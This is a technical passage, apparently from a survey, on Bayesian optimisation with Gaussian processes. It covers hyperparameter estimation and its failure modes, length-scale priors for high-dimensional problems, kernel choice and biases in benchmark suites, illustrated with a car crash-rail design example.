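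For given length-scales and exact results, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the signal variance is R̂ₙ²/n, where R̂ₙ is the norm of the smoothest curve through the n results after subtracting the best-fitting constant. If the objective is a draw from the prior, R̂ₙ² grows by about the signal variance with each run, so dividing by n is right. If the objective is in the RKHS with norm R, R̂ₙ cannot exceed R, so the estimated variance is at most R²/n and shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate.

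Because of this shrinkage, the error bound for a fixed prior no longer guarantees convergence. Its constant contains the ratio τ(R/σ_f)/τ(−R/σ_f), and R/σ_f is now at least √n, so the ratio is at least 237 after 4 runs, 560,000 after 16 and 94 million after 25. The ratio grows exponentially with n, while the rest of the bound shrinks only like a power of n.

A useless upper bound does not prove that the search fails, so Bull constructed a function on which it does fail. He worked with minimisation, and the steps below negate his function to give an example for maximisation.

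1. The score is 0 over most of the range and dips smoothly to −1 on one stretch, placed where the starting runs are unlikely to fall.
2. The search soon has a best score of 0. On the flat part the forecast equals the best score, so EI there is about 0.4 posterior standard deviations. This shrinks no faster than a power of n.
3. In the dip the forecast is about 1 below the best score. As the estimated variance shrinks, that shortfall becomes more and more standard deviations, and EI falls exponentially. After some finite number of runs the search never enters the dip again.
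4. Some small interval inside the dip therefore never gets a run. Bull adds a smooth peak there that reaches a score of 1.

The search gets the same results with or without the peak, so its best score stays at 0 and its simple regret at 1, however long it continues. Bull proves that this happens with probability arbitrarily close to 1, and that rescaling the function can make its norm arbitrarily small.

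As an invented example, suppose R̂ₙ settles at 3, and the posterior standard deviation in an untested gap inside the dip would be 0.5 under a prior with variance 1. With maximum likelihood, the standard deviation there is 0.5 × 3/√n. The dip quickly becomes unattractive, because the best score is 2 standard deviations above the forecast after 9 runs, 6.7 after 100 and 20 after 900.

### Bull's repair

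Bull's remedy is to set the signal variance to R̂ₙ², without dividing by n. In the example, the standard deviation in the gap then stays at 1.5, so the best score is always only 0.67 standard deviations above the forecast. He chose this variance to keep the constant in the bound small. The constant is small roughly when σ_f equals the objective's norm, and R̂ₙ is the natural estimate of that norm from the data.

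Bull adds a rule for when all results so far are equal. The estimated variance is then zero and EI is zero everywhere, so the search must choose points in a way that eventually covers the range, for example at random. With both changes, EI converges at the same rates as with a fixed prior for every function in the RKHS, even if the user also re-estimates the length-scales within fixed limits. Evaluating occasional random points, as Bull also proposes, makes even the maximum-likelihood version converge.

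The repaired guarantee is slightly weaker than the original. For a fixed prior, the same constant holds for every function with norm at most R. After the repair, the constant depends on the function, because the ratio R/R̂ₙ has no upper limit. Bull points out that every estimator of the norm has this weakness, since a function can look simple at all the tested points and still have a spike between them.

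The no-free-lunch argument also applies to estimating the prior. The function with the hidden peak and the one without it agree at every tested point, so any estimator returns the same hyperparameters for both. Estimating the length-scale therefore does not remove the need for an assumption about the untested part of the range.

Bull admits that his estimate is odd for anyone who believes the GP model. He replies that his counterexample is a reasonable function to optimise, even though a function that is constant on an interval has probability zero under the model.

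### Shrinking the length-scale on a schedule

The search can shorten the length-scale over time to allow for bumps that the data cannot reveal. Berkenkamp and colleagues start from a guess at the length-scale and divide it by a slowly growing function g(t) after t evaluations. They also raise the limit on the objective's norm. Shorter length-scales widen the error bars between evaluated points, so the upper confidence bound rule returns to regions it had stopped sampling.

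The method works because a function in the RKHS for one length-scale is also in the RKHS for every shorter one, so once the model contains the objective, shrinking the length-scale further never excludes it. The function's squared norm rises by at most a factor of ℓ/ℓ′ per input dimension, where ℓ is the old length-scale and ℓ′ the new one. In the regret bound, each evaluation can add up to 2B until the model contains the objective, where B is the objective's norm. After that, the usual bound for the upper confidence bound rule applies, but for a model that keeps growing.

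The second part limits how fast the length-scale may shrink. With a squared exponential kernel and d inputs, halving every length-scale can multiply the maximum information gain by 2ᵈ, or 64 for six variables. A logarithmic schedule, g(t) = log t, is slow enough for the average regret to go to zero. But if the first guess is 1 and the right length-scale is 0.1, g(t) must reach 10, which takes about 22,000 evaluations, and the engineer has only 65.

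For practical budgets, the researchers use a faster schedule. They choose a target curve for cumulative regret, such as t^0.9, and shorten the length-scale whenever their estimate of regret under the current model falls below the curve. They also apply this schedule to the MAP estimate of the length-scale, so the starting point still depends on the data.

On the function with one bump, averaging over hyperparameters overestimated the length-scale by a factor of about two, and the search got stuck at the wrong peak. The adaptive versions found nearly the best value almost as quickly as a search given the true hyperparameters, though with more cumulative regret. In a test tuning four settings of a handwritten-digit classifier, every method found good settings quickly. The new one kept exploring for longer, with no visible benefit from the guarantee.

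### Keeping several length-scales in play

The schedule keeps shortening the length-scale after reaching the right one, so the search then explores too much. Ziomek and colleagues keep the longer length-scales available when they add shorter ones. With one input and a first guess of 1, the candidates are 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and so on, each shorter than the last by a factor of e.

Before each evaluation the algorithm chooses a length-scale, fits a GP with it to all the data so far and applies the upper confidence bound rule. Much like the earlier method for an unknown ε, it divides the evaluations so that the candidate length-scales' regret bounds stay level, and it drops any candidate whose scores fall too far behind. Shorter length-scales get fewer evaluations because their bounds grow faster. When an evaluation chosen with a short length-scale finds a hidden peak, the algorithm drops the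 long ones.

Compared with a search that knows the best length-scale, the regret bound is worse by a factor of g(T)ᵈ for the steady schedule and d ln g(T) for the new algorithm. In the experiments, g(t) was about √t, so for five variables and 250 evaluations these factors are almost a million and 14, ignoring constants.

The study compared four ways of setting the length-scale of a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2. On a five-variable test function whose smoothness varies across its domain, maximum likelihood gave length-scales that were too long, and the steady schedule gave ones that were too short. The new method came closest to the length-scale that fits the function near its optimum, and it had the lowest regret. On two materials-design problems with four and five variables, maximum likelihood and averaging both got stuck on poor designs. The new method did well on both problems and the steady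 schedule on one.

The algorithm still uses one length-scale for all inputs, which suits few engineering problems, and the user must know the size of the noise. If two similar rails get very different scores, the cause may be a short length-scale or a noisy test. Ziomek and colleagues describe the case where the length-scale and the size of the noise are both unknown as an open problem.

### Giving the data less weight

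Another approach leaves the prior unchanged and gives the data less weight. Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, raise the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. With normal noise, this gives the same posterior as replacing the noise variance s² with s²/α. Suppose the engineer tests one rail ten times, with a noise variance of 0.25 and a prior variance of 1. The usual posterior standard deviation is 0.16, but with α = 0.25 it is 0.30.

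If the evaluations are exact, tempering changes nothing, because s² and s²/α are both zero. It could help the engineer with real crash tests but not with a simulation that always returns the same score for the same design, unless her model includes a noise term anyway.

For a fixed α, Li and Luo bound the cumulative regret of EI even when the kernel's hyperparameters change as data arrive. They assume that the objective's norm stays bounded over all allowed hyperparameters and that EI uses error bars rescaled to match the confidence limits in the theory. A smaller α reduces the part of the bound that comes from noise but increases the part that comes from pulling the forecasts towards the prior mean, so the smallest α does not necessarily give the tightest bound.

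They also propose a way to choose α during the search. After each evaluation, they compare the model's past forecasts with what happened:

α = √( (average predicted variance + s²) / (average predicted variance + average squared error) ),

with a maximum of 1. If the predicted variance averages 0.05, the noise variance is 0.25 and the squared errors average 0.90, then α is √(0.30/0.95) = 0.56. As the forecasts improve, α returns to 1. The regret theorem does not cover this changing α.

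They tested the changing α on 61 versions of standard test functions with strong noise, repeating each test five times. The table gives the number of functions on which tempering had lower final regret, then the number on which the ordinary posterior did, leaving out ties. The first rule maximises the probability of any improvement, and the last averages the square of the improvement.

| Noise | Probability of improvement | EI | Squared improvement |
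|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31–25 | 39–17 | 28–28 |
| Mixture of two normals | 35–25 | 37–22 | 34–24 |
| Stronger near the optimum | 25–33 | 36–18 | 31–26 |
| Heavy-tailed (Student's t) | 31–26 | 28–31 | 31–27 |

Tempering most clearly improves EI. The advantage disappears under heavy-tailed noise, probably because tempering still assumes normal errors. In a search for a strongly magnetic alloy of iron, gallium and palladium, EI reached an average signal of 7.26 with tempering and 6.21 without after 30 steps. But the squared-improvement rule without tempering reached 7.44, more than any tempered rule. These results, from ten repetitions per method, suggest that the search needed more exploration and that tempering was one of several ways to get it.

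*Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) goes further and replaces the Bayesian posterior itself with one chosen for how well it predicts. The paper reports better error bars under misspecification, but this finding comes from prediction problems, not from a search.

### Choosing and building kernels

The marginal likelihood can also be used to compare different kinds of kernel. A kernel with more hyperparameters can usually fit better, so a common criterion, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), adds a penalty for each one. BIC is −2 times the highest log marginal likelihood plus k log n, where k is the number of hyperparameters and n is the number of runs, and lower is better. Suppose that after 20 runs a kernel with two hyperparameters reaches a log marginal likelihood of −12, and one with five reaches −10. Their BIC scores are about 30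 and 35, so the simpler kernel has the better score.

The search can use one kernel family with an adjustable shape instead of a list of separate kernels. *ALAS* builds its kernels from alpha-stable distributions, which give correlations of the form exp(−(r/ℓ)ᵃ), with a between 0 and 2. The kernel is Matérn with ν = 1/2 at a = 1 and squared exponential at a = 2, so fitting a to the data determines whether the prior favours jagged or smooth functions.

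Another way is to build new kernels by adding and multiplying simple ones. With four basic kernels, there are 256 ways to write a combination of three, though many are equivalent. *Adaptive Kernel Design for Bayesian Optimization Is a Piece of CAKE* (2025) uses a large language model to combine and alter kernels as results arrive, and ranks the candidates by both their BIC and the improvement each one predicts. The language model's suggestions also draw on its training data, so the kernel no longer depends only on the results.

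When the list of candidate kernels is long and there are 20 results, some kernel will fit well by chance. Earlier kernels also influenced which points the search tested, so it may never collect the data that would favour a kernel suited to the untested part of the range.

Sandberg and Chehreghani (2025), in *Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling*, study two methods for choosing from a given list of priors during the search. One drops any prior that predicts badly. The other picks a prior at random according to the priors' current probabilities, draws a function from it, and evaluates the point where that function is highest. They prove that the average regret of the second method goes to zero.

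*Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) treats the wider problem of choosing among M learning algorithms while using them. Its bound on average-case regret is, up to logarithmic factors,

d*M√T + √(MT),

where d* measures the difficulty of the problem for the best algorithm on the list. The first term grows in proportion to M. Four kernels make it four times as large as for the best kernel alone, and 256 kernels make it 256 times as large, which guarantees almost nothing for a budget of a few hundred evaluations. The bound is a worst case for its class of problems, and it ignores what similar kernels have in common, so practice may be kinder.

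### The price of unknown smoothness

A wrong length-scale changes the constant in the rate of convergence, but a wrong smoothness parameter changes the exponent. In 2011 Bull described optimising functions of unknown smoothness as an open question. Later results show that the answer depends on which measure of regret the user cares about.

Adapting to the smoothness unavoidably increases cumulative regret on smooth objectives, as a simplified case without noise shows. Suppose the engineer makes 10,000 tests, and most designs score 0.5 below the best known one. A search that is very good on smooth objectives might have a total regret of 200 when no better design exists, so it can test those lower-scoring designs at most 400 times. Now suppose the score may be rougher, with a narrow peak that is 0.3 better than the best known design and could be at any of 500 separate places among the lower-scoring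 designs. The search leaves at least 100 of these places untested, and if the peak is at one of them, it loses at least 0.3 on every test, or 3,000 in total. Testing all 500 places once would find the peak, but would raise the total regret on the smooth objective from 200 to 250.

*Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits* (2023) proves a general version for functions of one input. If an algorithm does not know the smoothness and has small regret on every function in the smoother RKHS ball, it must have larger regret than necessary on at least one function in the rougher ball. *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits* (2019) proves a similar impossibility result for problems where the best action depends on circumstances that change from trial to trial, such as which patient a doctor is treating. This result rules out adapting without extra regret between some pairs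 of smoothness levels, though not necessarily all.

Not knowing how smooth the function is increases simple regret only slightly. *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits* (2019) compares simple and cumulative regret for functions of one variable that change by at most L|x − x′|ᵃ between any two points x and x′, where a smaller a allows rougher functions. Not knowing L and a multiplies the cumulative regret by a power of T, but the simple regret only by a power of log T.

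Simple regret depends only on the final recommended design, so poor results during the search do not add to it. If the smoothness a is known, the best achievable simple regret after T noisy tests shrinks like T^(−a/(2a + 1)), which is T^(−1/3) for a = 1 and T^(−1/4) for a = 1/2. A user who does not know a can try five values, give each a fifth of the budget, and then compare the five recommended designs with a few more tests. If a = 1 is correct, using only a fifth of the budget makes the simple regret about 5^(1/3) ≈ 1.7 times as large.

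The engineer cares about simple regret, so she would incur the smaller penalty. Even so, dividing 65 runs among five guesses would leave her 13 for each.

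## High-dimensional problems as a test of the prior

The crash problem has six variables. MOPTA08, a test problem that Donald Jones presented at a conference in 2008, has 124, and the goal is to find the lightest car. Until recently most researchers thought that a Gaussian process over all the inputs stopped being useful at about 20 variables, and they built special methods for larger problems. In 2024 a new prior on the length-scales, along with a few smaller changes, let the standard method match or beat most of these special methods on problems with up to 6,392 variables.

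### Distance and lost correlation

Suppose the engineer picks two designs at random, with every variable scaled to run from 0 to 1. The squared difference in each variable averages 1/6, so with D variables the squared distance between the designs averages D/6. Under a squared exponential kernel with a length-scale of 0.5 for every variable, the correlation at that distance is

exp(−(D/6)/(2 × 0.5²)) = exp(−D/3).

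Suppose the prior uses a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 0.5, and designs are drawn uniformly from the unit cube. Two designs separated by the average squared distance then have a correlation of 0.72 with one variable, 0.14 with six and 0.0003 with 24. With 24 variables the squared distance averages 4, with a standard deviation of about 1, so almost all pairs are far apart. The model therefore treats nearly every untested design as unrelated to the tested ones and predicts the prior mean there. Adding variables at a fixed length-scale has the same effect as shrinking the length-scale to zero, as the engineer did in the no-free-lunch example.

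*Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) uses the maximum information gain to measure how badly this affects the model. With 18 variables and a length-scale of 0.5, the model needed about 3,000 evenly spread points before it differed visibly from one in which all scores are independent. With 24 variables, 5,000 points were not enough.

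### Structural assumptions

The special methods restore the correlation by assuming that the objective, or the search, is simpler than expected for the number of variables. The table compares some of these assumptions for 24 variables and a length-scale of 0.5. It gives the correlation between two designs that differ in every variable by 0.41, the root-mean-square difference. In the last row, the differences shrink in proportion to the box.

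| Assumption | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0003 |
| The score is the sum of 12 functions of two variables each | 0.51 |
| Only four variables matter | 0.26 |
| The search stays inside a box with sides of 0.4 | 0.28 |

Additive models make the first of these assumptions. They require the variables to be divided into groups, and a wrong grouping leaves out any interaction between variables in different groups. One recent method draws the groups at random.

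SAASBO, by David Eriksson and Martin Jankowiak, assumes that few variables matter. Its prior makes most length-scales very long unless the data support shorter ones, and the method averages over many possible sets of length-scales, which is slow. On a problem with 388 variables, a single fit late in the search took Hvarfner and his co-authors more than five minutes, so they stopped SAASBO at 500 evaluations.

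Subspace methods such as REMBO and BAxUS assume that the score changes along only a few directions, each of which may combine many variables, so they search only a low-dimensional set of designs. *Bayesian optimization on amortized search space* (2026) measures how much worse the result is when that set does not contain the best design. In a minimisation test, random search within a set that contained the true minimum ended 0.012 above it after 60 evaluations. When the best design in the set was 0.0625 worse than the true minimum, the search ended 0.075 above it, so the full bias was added to the error from the search itself. Such a restriction helps as long as its bias is smaller than the regret of searching all designs with the same budget, and that regret grows with the number of variables.

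Most of a high-dimensional space lies close to its boundary. With 24 variables that each run from 0 to 1, 92 per cent of designs have at least one variable within 0.05 of a limit. Oh, Gavves and Welling introduced cylindrical kernels in 2018 to address this, in a method called BOCK. It describes a design by its direction and distance from the centre, and stretches the space so that the centre takes up more of it. The method suits objectives whose best designs lie away from the boundary.

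A trust region is a box around the best design so far. TuRBO, the best-known method of this kind, searches only inside such a box, enlarging it after several successes and shrinking it after several failures. When the box becomes very small, the search starts again elsewhere. The user assumes that local search from a reasonable starting point will lead to a good enough design.

### Length-scales that grow with the number of variables

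Hvarfner and his co-authors kept the ordinary Gaussian process and changed its prior on the length-scales. Distances between random designs grow like √D, so they let the length-scales grow at the same rate. Each length-scale has a log-normal prior, which means that its logarithm is normal:

log ℓ ~ N(√2 + ½ log D, 3).

The variance of 3 corresponds to a standard deviation of √3. The mode of this prior is 0.205√D. The next table uses the squared exponential kernel and compares that mode with a fixed length-scale of 0.5.

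| Variables | Typical distance between designs | Correlation, length-scale 0.5 | Mode of the scaled prior | Correlation at the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 24 | 2.0 | 0.0003 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 124 | 4.5 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.3 | 0.14 |
| 6,392 | 33 | 10⁻⁹²⁵ | 16 | 0.14 |

At the prior's mode, random designs in a problem with 6,392 variables are as strongly correlated as those in a six-variable problem with a length-scale of 0.5. The prior is very wide, with 96 per cent of its probability above the mode, so the estimated length-scale can easily become much longer if the data show that a variable has little effect.

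This is a strong assumption about the objective. With 124 variables and length-scales at the mode, the score is expected to cross its average only 0.14 times as one variable moves across its whole range. If all the variables move together from one corner of the space to the opposite corner, the expected number of crossings is 1.6 for any D, the same as for the one-variable rail with a length-scale of 0.2. Under this prior, each variable is therefore likely to have a small, simple effect, and the variety comes from changing many at once.

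Besides changing the prior, the team fixed the signal variance at 1, because its maximum-likelihood estimate divides by the number of evaluations, as in Bull's non-convergence theorem. That estimate shrank sharply during the search on two of their test problems. Another change, whose importance is easy to miss, was to begin half of the search for the point with the highest expected improvement (EI) near the best design so far.

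### Expected improvement in an uninformed model

Hvarfner and colleagues proved that, with many variables, an uninformed model keeps EI near the best design found so far. Many researchers had believed that EI would instead waste its runs on the edges of the space, where uncertainty is highest. Let c be the prior mean, σ_f the prior standard deviation and y_max the best result so far, with y_max above c. Suppose the results are uncorrelated with one another, and a candidate has correlation ρ with the best design and none with the others. The candidate's predicted mean is then c + ρ(y_max − c), and its standard deviation is σ_f√(1 − ρ²).

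Far from all the data, ρ is zero. A small increase in ρ raises the forecast in proportion to ρ but lowers the standard deviation only in proportion to ρ², so EI rises as the candidate approaches the best design. At the point where EI is highest, the correlation satisfies

ρ √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) ≥ (y_max − c)/σ_f.

If the best result is one prior standard deviation above the mean, the point with the highest EI must have a correlation ρ of at least 0.54 with the best design. The exact value is 0.67, as in the engineer's first run. For a result two standard deviations above the mean, the bound is 0.75 and the exact value is 0.86. With a length-scale of 0.5, a correlation of 0.67 corresponds to a distance of 0.45, while two random designs with 24 variables are about 2 apart. EI is therefore highest close to the best design, and the method becomes a local search.

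However, the software may not find that point. EI rises noticeably above its background level only within about two length-scales of the best design. A ball of that radius fills at most 0.2 per cent of the space with 24 variables, and less than 10⁻³⁹ of it with 100 variables. Everywhere else EI is practically flat, so a program that starts from random designs and follows the slope of EI barely moves and returns one of those designs.

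Papenmeier and colleagues found that, with 100 variables, a model with short length-scales searched at random when the program looked for the highest EI from random starting designs only. When the program also started from copies of the best designs with about 20 of their variables changed, the same model searched locally. The earlier belief that the standard method fails with many variables therefore partly reflected software defaults.

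### Results up to 6,392 variables

Hvarfner and colleagues first tested the priors on two standard functions, with four and six variables, to which they added variables that had no effect, for a total of up to 1,000. SAASBO assumes that only a few variables matter, which is exactly true here. It did best on average, with the scaled prior second, and beat the scaled prior on four of these problems, but it was too slow to run with 1,000 variables. An engineer who knows that only a few variables matter should therefore still prefer a prior that encodes this.

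On four engineering and control tasks with 12 to 32 variables, the scaled prior matched or beat TuRBO. The study then included five larger problems from earlier papers, with 20 repetitions for most methods.

| Problem | Variables | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| MOPTA08, the car design | 124 | SAASBO |
| Lasso-DNA, the penalties in a regression on genetic data | 180 | Scaled prior |
| SVM, the settings of a support vector machine | 388 | Scaled prior |
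| Ant, a controller for a simulated robot | 888 | A subspace method |
| Humanoid, a controller for another simulated robot | 6,392 | Scaled prior |

The scaled prior came first on all but two problems, and second on those. The gamma prior, the usual default until then, was slightly better on a few tasks, but with it the optimiser mostly searched close to the best of its starting designs.

The Humanoid result is hard to explain by the accuracy of the model. The objective has 6,392 variables, so even a linear approximation around one point has 6,392 slopes, and Doumont and colleagues note that about 1,000 evaluations are too few to fit one. The scaled prior may make the search efficient without modelling the objective accurately.

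### The same results without the prior

Papenmeier and his co-authors trace part of the earlier failures to numerical trouble in estimating the length-scales. The usual software starts each length-scale at 0.69 and adjusts it by following the gradient of the likelihood. With a Matérn kernel of ν = 5/2, the typical correlation between two points at that value is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ for 124 variables and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ for 888. With 888 variables, the likelihood is too flat for the software to adjust the length-scales, as it was in their test with 1,000 variables. The starting value of 0.69 therefore failed on Ant and Humanoid, though it worked acceptably on MOPTA08 and Lasso-DNA.

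Their own method puts no prior on the length-scales. It estimates them by maximum likelihood, starting each at √D/10, and includes altered copies of the best designs when it searches for the next run. It did about as well as the scaled prior, with better results on MOPTA08 and Ant and worse results on Lasso-DNA and Humanoid. A particular log-normal distribution is therefore not essential. However, the method still uses the √D rule to set the starting values, which matter most when the data are least informative.

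Optimisation can be hard even with few variables. In another test, the objective had only two variables and was drawn from a GP with a length-scale of 0.025, and the search used the correct prior. After 100 evaluations, EI had stayed near one peak and missed the best one. The space is 40 length-scales wide in each direction, so 100 evaluations cannot cover it. The scaled prior works on objectives that are simple despite having many variables, and it would also fail on one that varied this quickly.

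### A linear model on a sphere

If assuming more smoothness helps, a linear model is the natural extreme. The ordinary linear kernel, which keeps EI on the boundary, performed very badly on most of the large problems that Doumont and his co-authors tried. They changed it by mapping each design onto a sphere first. Variables run from −1 to 1, and z is the design after division by the length-scales. The mapping is

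P(z) = (2z₁, …, 2z_D, ‖z‖² − 1)/(‖z‖² + 1),

where ‖z‖ is the length of z. The kernel is b₀ + b₁P(z)ᵀP(z′), with b₀ and b₁ positive and adding up to 1. The model is still linear regression, with one more input than before.

The prediction no longer always peaks on the boundary, as a one-variable example shows. If the fitted weights on the two components of P are 1/2 and −1, the prediction is −0.5 at x = −1 and 0.5 at x = 1, but 1 at x = 0.5.

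The first D coordinates of P(z) have norm 2‖z‖/(‖z‖² + 1), which is greatest when ‖z‖ = 1. With many variables and length-scales of √(D/3), ‖z‖ is very close to 1 for random designs. At a corner ‖z‖ is √3, and the norm of those coordinates falls to 0.87. Moving out to a corner therefore no longer makes the prediction more extreme in every direction. On the SVM benchmark, the ordinary linear model put almost every variable of its chosen designs at a bound, while the spherical one put almost none there.

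With 1,000 evaluations, the spherical model matched the best methods on six problems with 60 to 6,392 variables. On Lasso-DNA and Humanoid, its progress was statistically indistinguishable from the scaled prior's. Adding higher powers to the model, up to the fifth, made almost no difference. The spherical model also beat the scaled prior on nine molecular design tasks in which the search space was a 256-variable code learned by a neural network.

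Doumont and colleagues then tested whether the models that optimised better also predicted better. They fitted three models to 400 evenly spread designs and predicted the scores of 100 others. The squared exponential model generally predicted best, and the two linear models did about equally well, although only the spherical one optimised well. The three models also predicted equally well when they were fitted to data from a real search and used to predict its next 100 results, so a user could not have worked out which model to choose from either test.

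This weakens the case for selecting a prior by its predictions, as Jones and his co-authors recommended for their small problems. Doumont and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that EI tends to choose designs close together, where almost any smooth function is nearly linear, but they regard the question as open.

### Simpler and more elaborate kernels

Two papers from 2026 tested these ideas and disagreed about how complicated a kernel should be. In *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026) replaced the separate length-scales with a single shared one, because the likelihood depends on the length-scales only through the distances between tested designs.

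Suppose the engineer has tested two designs that differ by 0.3 in both thickness and weld spacing. Length-scales of 0.2 and 0.2 give them the same correlation as length-scales of 0.15 and 0.42, so their scores cannot favour either choice. A third design differs from the first by 0.3 in weld spacing only. Its correlation with the first is 0.32 under the equal length-scales and 0.78 under the unequal ones, so the engineer's forecast for it depends on which length-scales she chooses.

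Ten starting designs have 45 distances between them, so with more than 45 variables some changes to the length-scales must leave the likelihood unchanged. The choice among length-scales that differ only by such changes depends on the prior alone.

Tang and his co-authors tested the shared length-scale on objectives with 100 variables, drawn from GPs with a different length-scale for each variable. The shared length-scale was wrong by construction, yet it reached better median results at all three moderate levels of variation. A wrong assumption can do less harm than estimating a hundred length-scales from a few hundred evaluations. When the true length-scales could differ by a factor of up to 199, separate ones did better. On simulated robots and other realistic tasks the shared length-scale often won, though the SVM results leaned towards separate ones.

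Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Kernel Discovery Towards Understanding High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, took the opposite approach and had a language model propose new kernel formulas during each search. The program kept those that best predicted each result from the others. The study compared 17 methods on five problems, with 1,000 evaluations in batches of 20 and four repetitions. The table gives the average rank of some of the methods.

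| Method | Average rank out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Kernels proposed during the search | 1.2 |
| BOCK | 6.1 |
| Squared exponential with the scaled prior | 6.6 |
| Spherical linear | 8.2 |
| Ordinary linear | 13.0 |

The spherical linear kernel beat the squared exponential on the Humanoid robot and on a path-planning task, but did worse on MOPTA08, Lasso-DNA and SVM. Its advantage seems to depend on the problem and perhaps on whether evaluations are batched, which they were not in Doumont and colleagues' main comparison. Many of the successful new kernels combined several warpings of the space, and some were non-stationary. Some gains were small. On MOPTA08, where lower is better, the new kernels reached 216.8, compared with 217.8 for the squared exponential and 215.8 for an ordinary Matérn kernel.

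### Local search, easy problems and central optima

Papenmeier and colleagues attribute success with around 1,000 variables to local search. They measured how widely each method searched by the length of the shortest route through all its tested designs. The scaled prior had the shortest routes of the methods they compared. On the two largest problems, the failing default's routes were as long as those of random search. Koratikere and Leifsson (2025) provide separate support in *Scalable Neural Network-based Blackbox Optimization*. Their method uses a neural network with no estimate of uncertainty and samples around the best design, in a region that grows and shrinks much as TuRBO's does. It beat the strongest of four rival methods on most problems with 10 to 102 variables, using 40 to 60 per cent fewer evaluations.

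Locality cannot fully explain the scaled prior's advantage, because TuRBO also searches locally and did worse on all five large problems. The scaled prior may also help by letting every result, including those some distance away, contribute to the estimated slope.

Some of the problems are also easier than their size suggests. Papenmeier and his co-authors called a variable secondary if more than half of the best designs found with the scaled prior set it at one of its limits. About 93 of the 124 variables in MOPTA08 were secondary, and 111 of the 180 in Lasso-DNA. Randomising the secondary variables did much less harm than randomising the others. SVM is also known to depend mainly on a few variables. A model with long length-scales needs only a few evaluations to learn that a variable should be at its limit, which leaves the rest for the other variables.

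The location of the best design also matters. On Ant, one subspace method was far ahead before it had learned anything, because its starting designs were close to the centre of the space. If a method draws its starting designs from the diagonal, where all variables are equal, about one in ten has every variable within 0.1 of the centre on a scale from −1 to 1. For designs drawn at random from the whole space of 888 variables, the chance is 10⁻⁸⁸⁸.

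This kind of advantage occurs in several benchmarks. Tang and colleagues left BAxUS out of two comparisons on artificial functions because its starting designs fell almost on the optimum. Hvarfner and colleagues shifted one of their test functions to avoid rewarding searches along the diagonal. Yun and colleagues dropped Ant because random starting designs have an advantage on it.

A Gaussian process can bias the search towards particular regions. According to *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization* (Bånkestad and Sjölund, 2026), its uncertainty is usually higher near corners because designs there have fewer tested neighbours. Bånkestad and Sjölund built objectives with several dips of identical shape in different places and varied which dip was deepest. With three variables and a confidence-bound rule that explored strongly, corners received 60 per cent of the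 first five evaluations despite making up 2.5 per cent of the space, while the interior received 2 per cent despite making up 35 per cent.

The rule reached the deepest dip in 83 per cent of runs when the dip was near a corner, and in 19 per cent when it was in the interior. Three versions that reweighted the uncertainty by position reached the corner dip in 17 to 33 per cent of runs and the interior dip in 50 to 69 per cent. When exploration was low, the differences almost disappeared. The experiments had at most six variables, so they do not show what happens with hundreds, but they do show that moving the optimum can change which of two search rules does better.

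### The benchmark set as an unstated prior

Wolpert's inner-product formula can be applied to benchmark sets. Researchers who rank methods by their average result on five problems implicitly choose a P(f) that gives each problem a probability of 1/5 and every other objective a probability of zero. Adjusting a prior until it does well on those problems aligns it with this distribution.

The constants √2 and √3 in the scaled prior could contain information of this kind. Papenmeier and colleagues say that practitioners usually have no beliefs about length-scales and rely on whatever has done well in benchmarks. The prior these practitioners use therefore comes from the benchmark suite.

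Which method looks best can depend on the benchmark suite. The next table gives the final ranks, out of five methods, of the scaled prior and the maximum-likelihood method of Papenmeier and his co-authors on their four problems.

| Problem | Scaled prior | Maximum likelihood, scaled start |
|---|---|---|
| MOPTA08 | 2 | 1 |
| Lasso-DNA | 1 | 4 |
| Ant | 4 | 2 |
| Humanoid | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.25 |

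The scaled prior leads by 1.3 to 2.3 if Ant is left out, but maximum likelihood leads by 1.7 to 2.3 if Lasso-DNA is left out instead. Either choice would be easy to defend, since a lucky starting point helps on Ant and many of the variables in Lasso-DNA hardly matter.

The best method also depends on the function when the test functions are artificial and have 100 variables. After 1,000 evaluations, TuRBO was best on the Levy function, the evolution strategy CMA-ES on Schwefel and the scaled prior on Griewank. Papenmeier and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem in discussing these results. *Agentic High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Hypothesis- and Evidence-Guided Search* (2026), a more recent comparison, used four functions with 100 to 300 variables and hid their names from the methods. Sparse or full-dimensional search was best on one function and a trust region on another.

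*BO4Mob* (2025), which proposes new benchmarks based on urban traffic, argues that the field relies on a narrow set of problem families. Artificial functions are quick to evaluate but unrealistic, and most tests based on tuning machine-learning models have fewer than ten variables. The larger tests come mainly from the few sources described above, so a method could do well on all of them and still fail on a new kind of problem.

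There are reasons to think the scaled prior was not simply fitted to its benchmarks. It has only two constants to adjust, and Hvarfner and colleagues found similar results on most problems when they made the typical length-scale 1.65 times longer or shorter. The problems also come from unrelated fields, including car design, genetics and robot control. The greater risk is probably that the suite favours objectives with a few influential variables or a broad trend, because those are the ones on which a search with 1,000 evaluations makes visible progress.

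Good benchmark results are stronger evidence when the suite includes a problem similar to the user's. For example, MOPTA08 resembles the problem of an engineer choosing 124 thicknesses. A user whose objective does not closely resemble any problem in the suite could start from the scaled prior, but would need another reason to expect each variable to have a small, simple effect.

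## Priors taken from experts, past tasks and trained models

An engineer who has designed crash structures for years may know things about rails that she couldn't learn from a benchmark suite or her first few runs. Often she knows roughly where the best design is. She might expect the best thickness to be near 0.4, but have no view on length-scales or on how high the best score will be.

### Beliefs about the location of the optimum

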